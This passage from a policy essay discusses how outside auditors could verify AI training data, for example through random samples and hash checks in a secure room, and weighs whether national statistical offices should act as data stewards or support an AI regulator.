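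The access outside auditors need depends on the question they are asked to answer. A list of sources may be enough for a licence search. To measure error rates, auditors need to draw their own random sample, because the usual confidence interval is not valid if the developer picked the documents. To check a filter, they need both the text it rejected and the text it kept. For preference data, they also need the annotation guide and an identifier for each annotator, but not the annotators' names.

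None of this requires the developer to publish the corpus. The developer could give the auditor a hash of every document, and the auditor would then pick a random sample. The developer would show those documents in a secure room, where the auditor would recalculate the hashes to check that nobody had swapped a bad document for a better one. This procedure can't prove that the list is complete. The auditor could compare the total length of the listed documents with the amount of text in the training logs, but the developer keeps those logs too.

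An auditor who depends on the developer for fees or future access may be reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor, fixing the fee in advance and publishing the report whatever it contains. The developer would keep the right to correct factual errors and to ask for the removal of personal details or trade secrets.

### Should statistical offices do the job?

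Statistical offices already have many of the necessary skills, and some people want them to have a larger role in managing data generally. *A cross-national view on NSOs and data stewardship in times of crisis* (2021), by Statistics Netherlands and Statistics Canada, argues that the COVID-19 pandemic showed the need for good data stewardship, meaning responsible management of data so that others can use them. The two offices consider statistical offices uniquely placed to lead it because of their special mandate. Both would gain influence from such a role, so their argument needs independent support.

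The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, examined 16 offices in *National statistical offices as emerging trusted intermediaries in data governance* (2025) and found that many already help public bodies, researchers and sometimes companies to share data. The offices have strong privacy safeguards, public trust and secure facilities where researchers can analyse confidential records. An auditor of a secret corpus would need such a facility. But the OECD says that offices need more money and support to take on these roles.

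In July 2026 the OECD also argued that statistical offices should watch over the whole path from a published figure to the user, and set standards for unofficial data used in public decisions. Its reason was that many people now get official figures from chatbots, which may leave out the date, the source or a later correction. It cites a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction.

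Reister, whose objection to treating data as statistics came up earlier, takes the opposite view in *Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem*. Promoting the widest possible use of data conflicts with keeping survey records for statistics alone, and an office that tried to do both might lose the trust of the people who answer its surveys. Reister sees five options:

1. Appoint no data steward for now.
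2. Give the statistical office a small stewardship role.
3. Give the role to another organisation, with the statistical office in support.
4. Put both roles in the statistical office but keep them separate.
5. Merge them completely, which would probably require new laws.

Reister strongly supports having a national data steward, but does not want statistical offices simply to take on the role under their existing mandates. The offices would benefit from a steward because it could improve their access to administrative and private data.

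None of these proposals is about auditing training data, where the conflict that worries Reister is weaker because an auditor does not have to share the developer's data and can keep them apart from survey records. But the office's staff could still end up judging whether a chatbot should refuse a request or take a side on a moral question, and people who disliked the verdict might trust the office's unemployment figures less. Money is another obstacle. While ONS was repairing the Labour Force Survey, it cut the extra sample and the number of interviewers for the Annual Population Survey. An office that short of resources can hardly spare statisticians to read web pages for an audit.

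A version of the third option seems the most practical. A separate AI regulator would appoint auditors and decide whether a dataset keeps its label. The statistical office would supply population figures to compare with the annotators, help design the samples, and perhaps provide the secure room. For the medical chatbot, pharmacists would check the doses. The developer would state the alignment purpose publicly before the audit began, so it could not choose an easier one after seeing the results.
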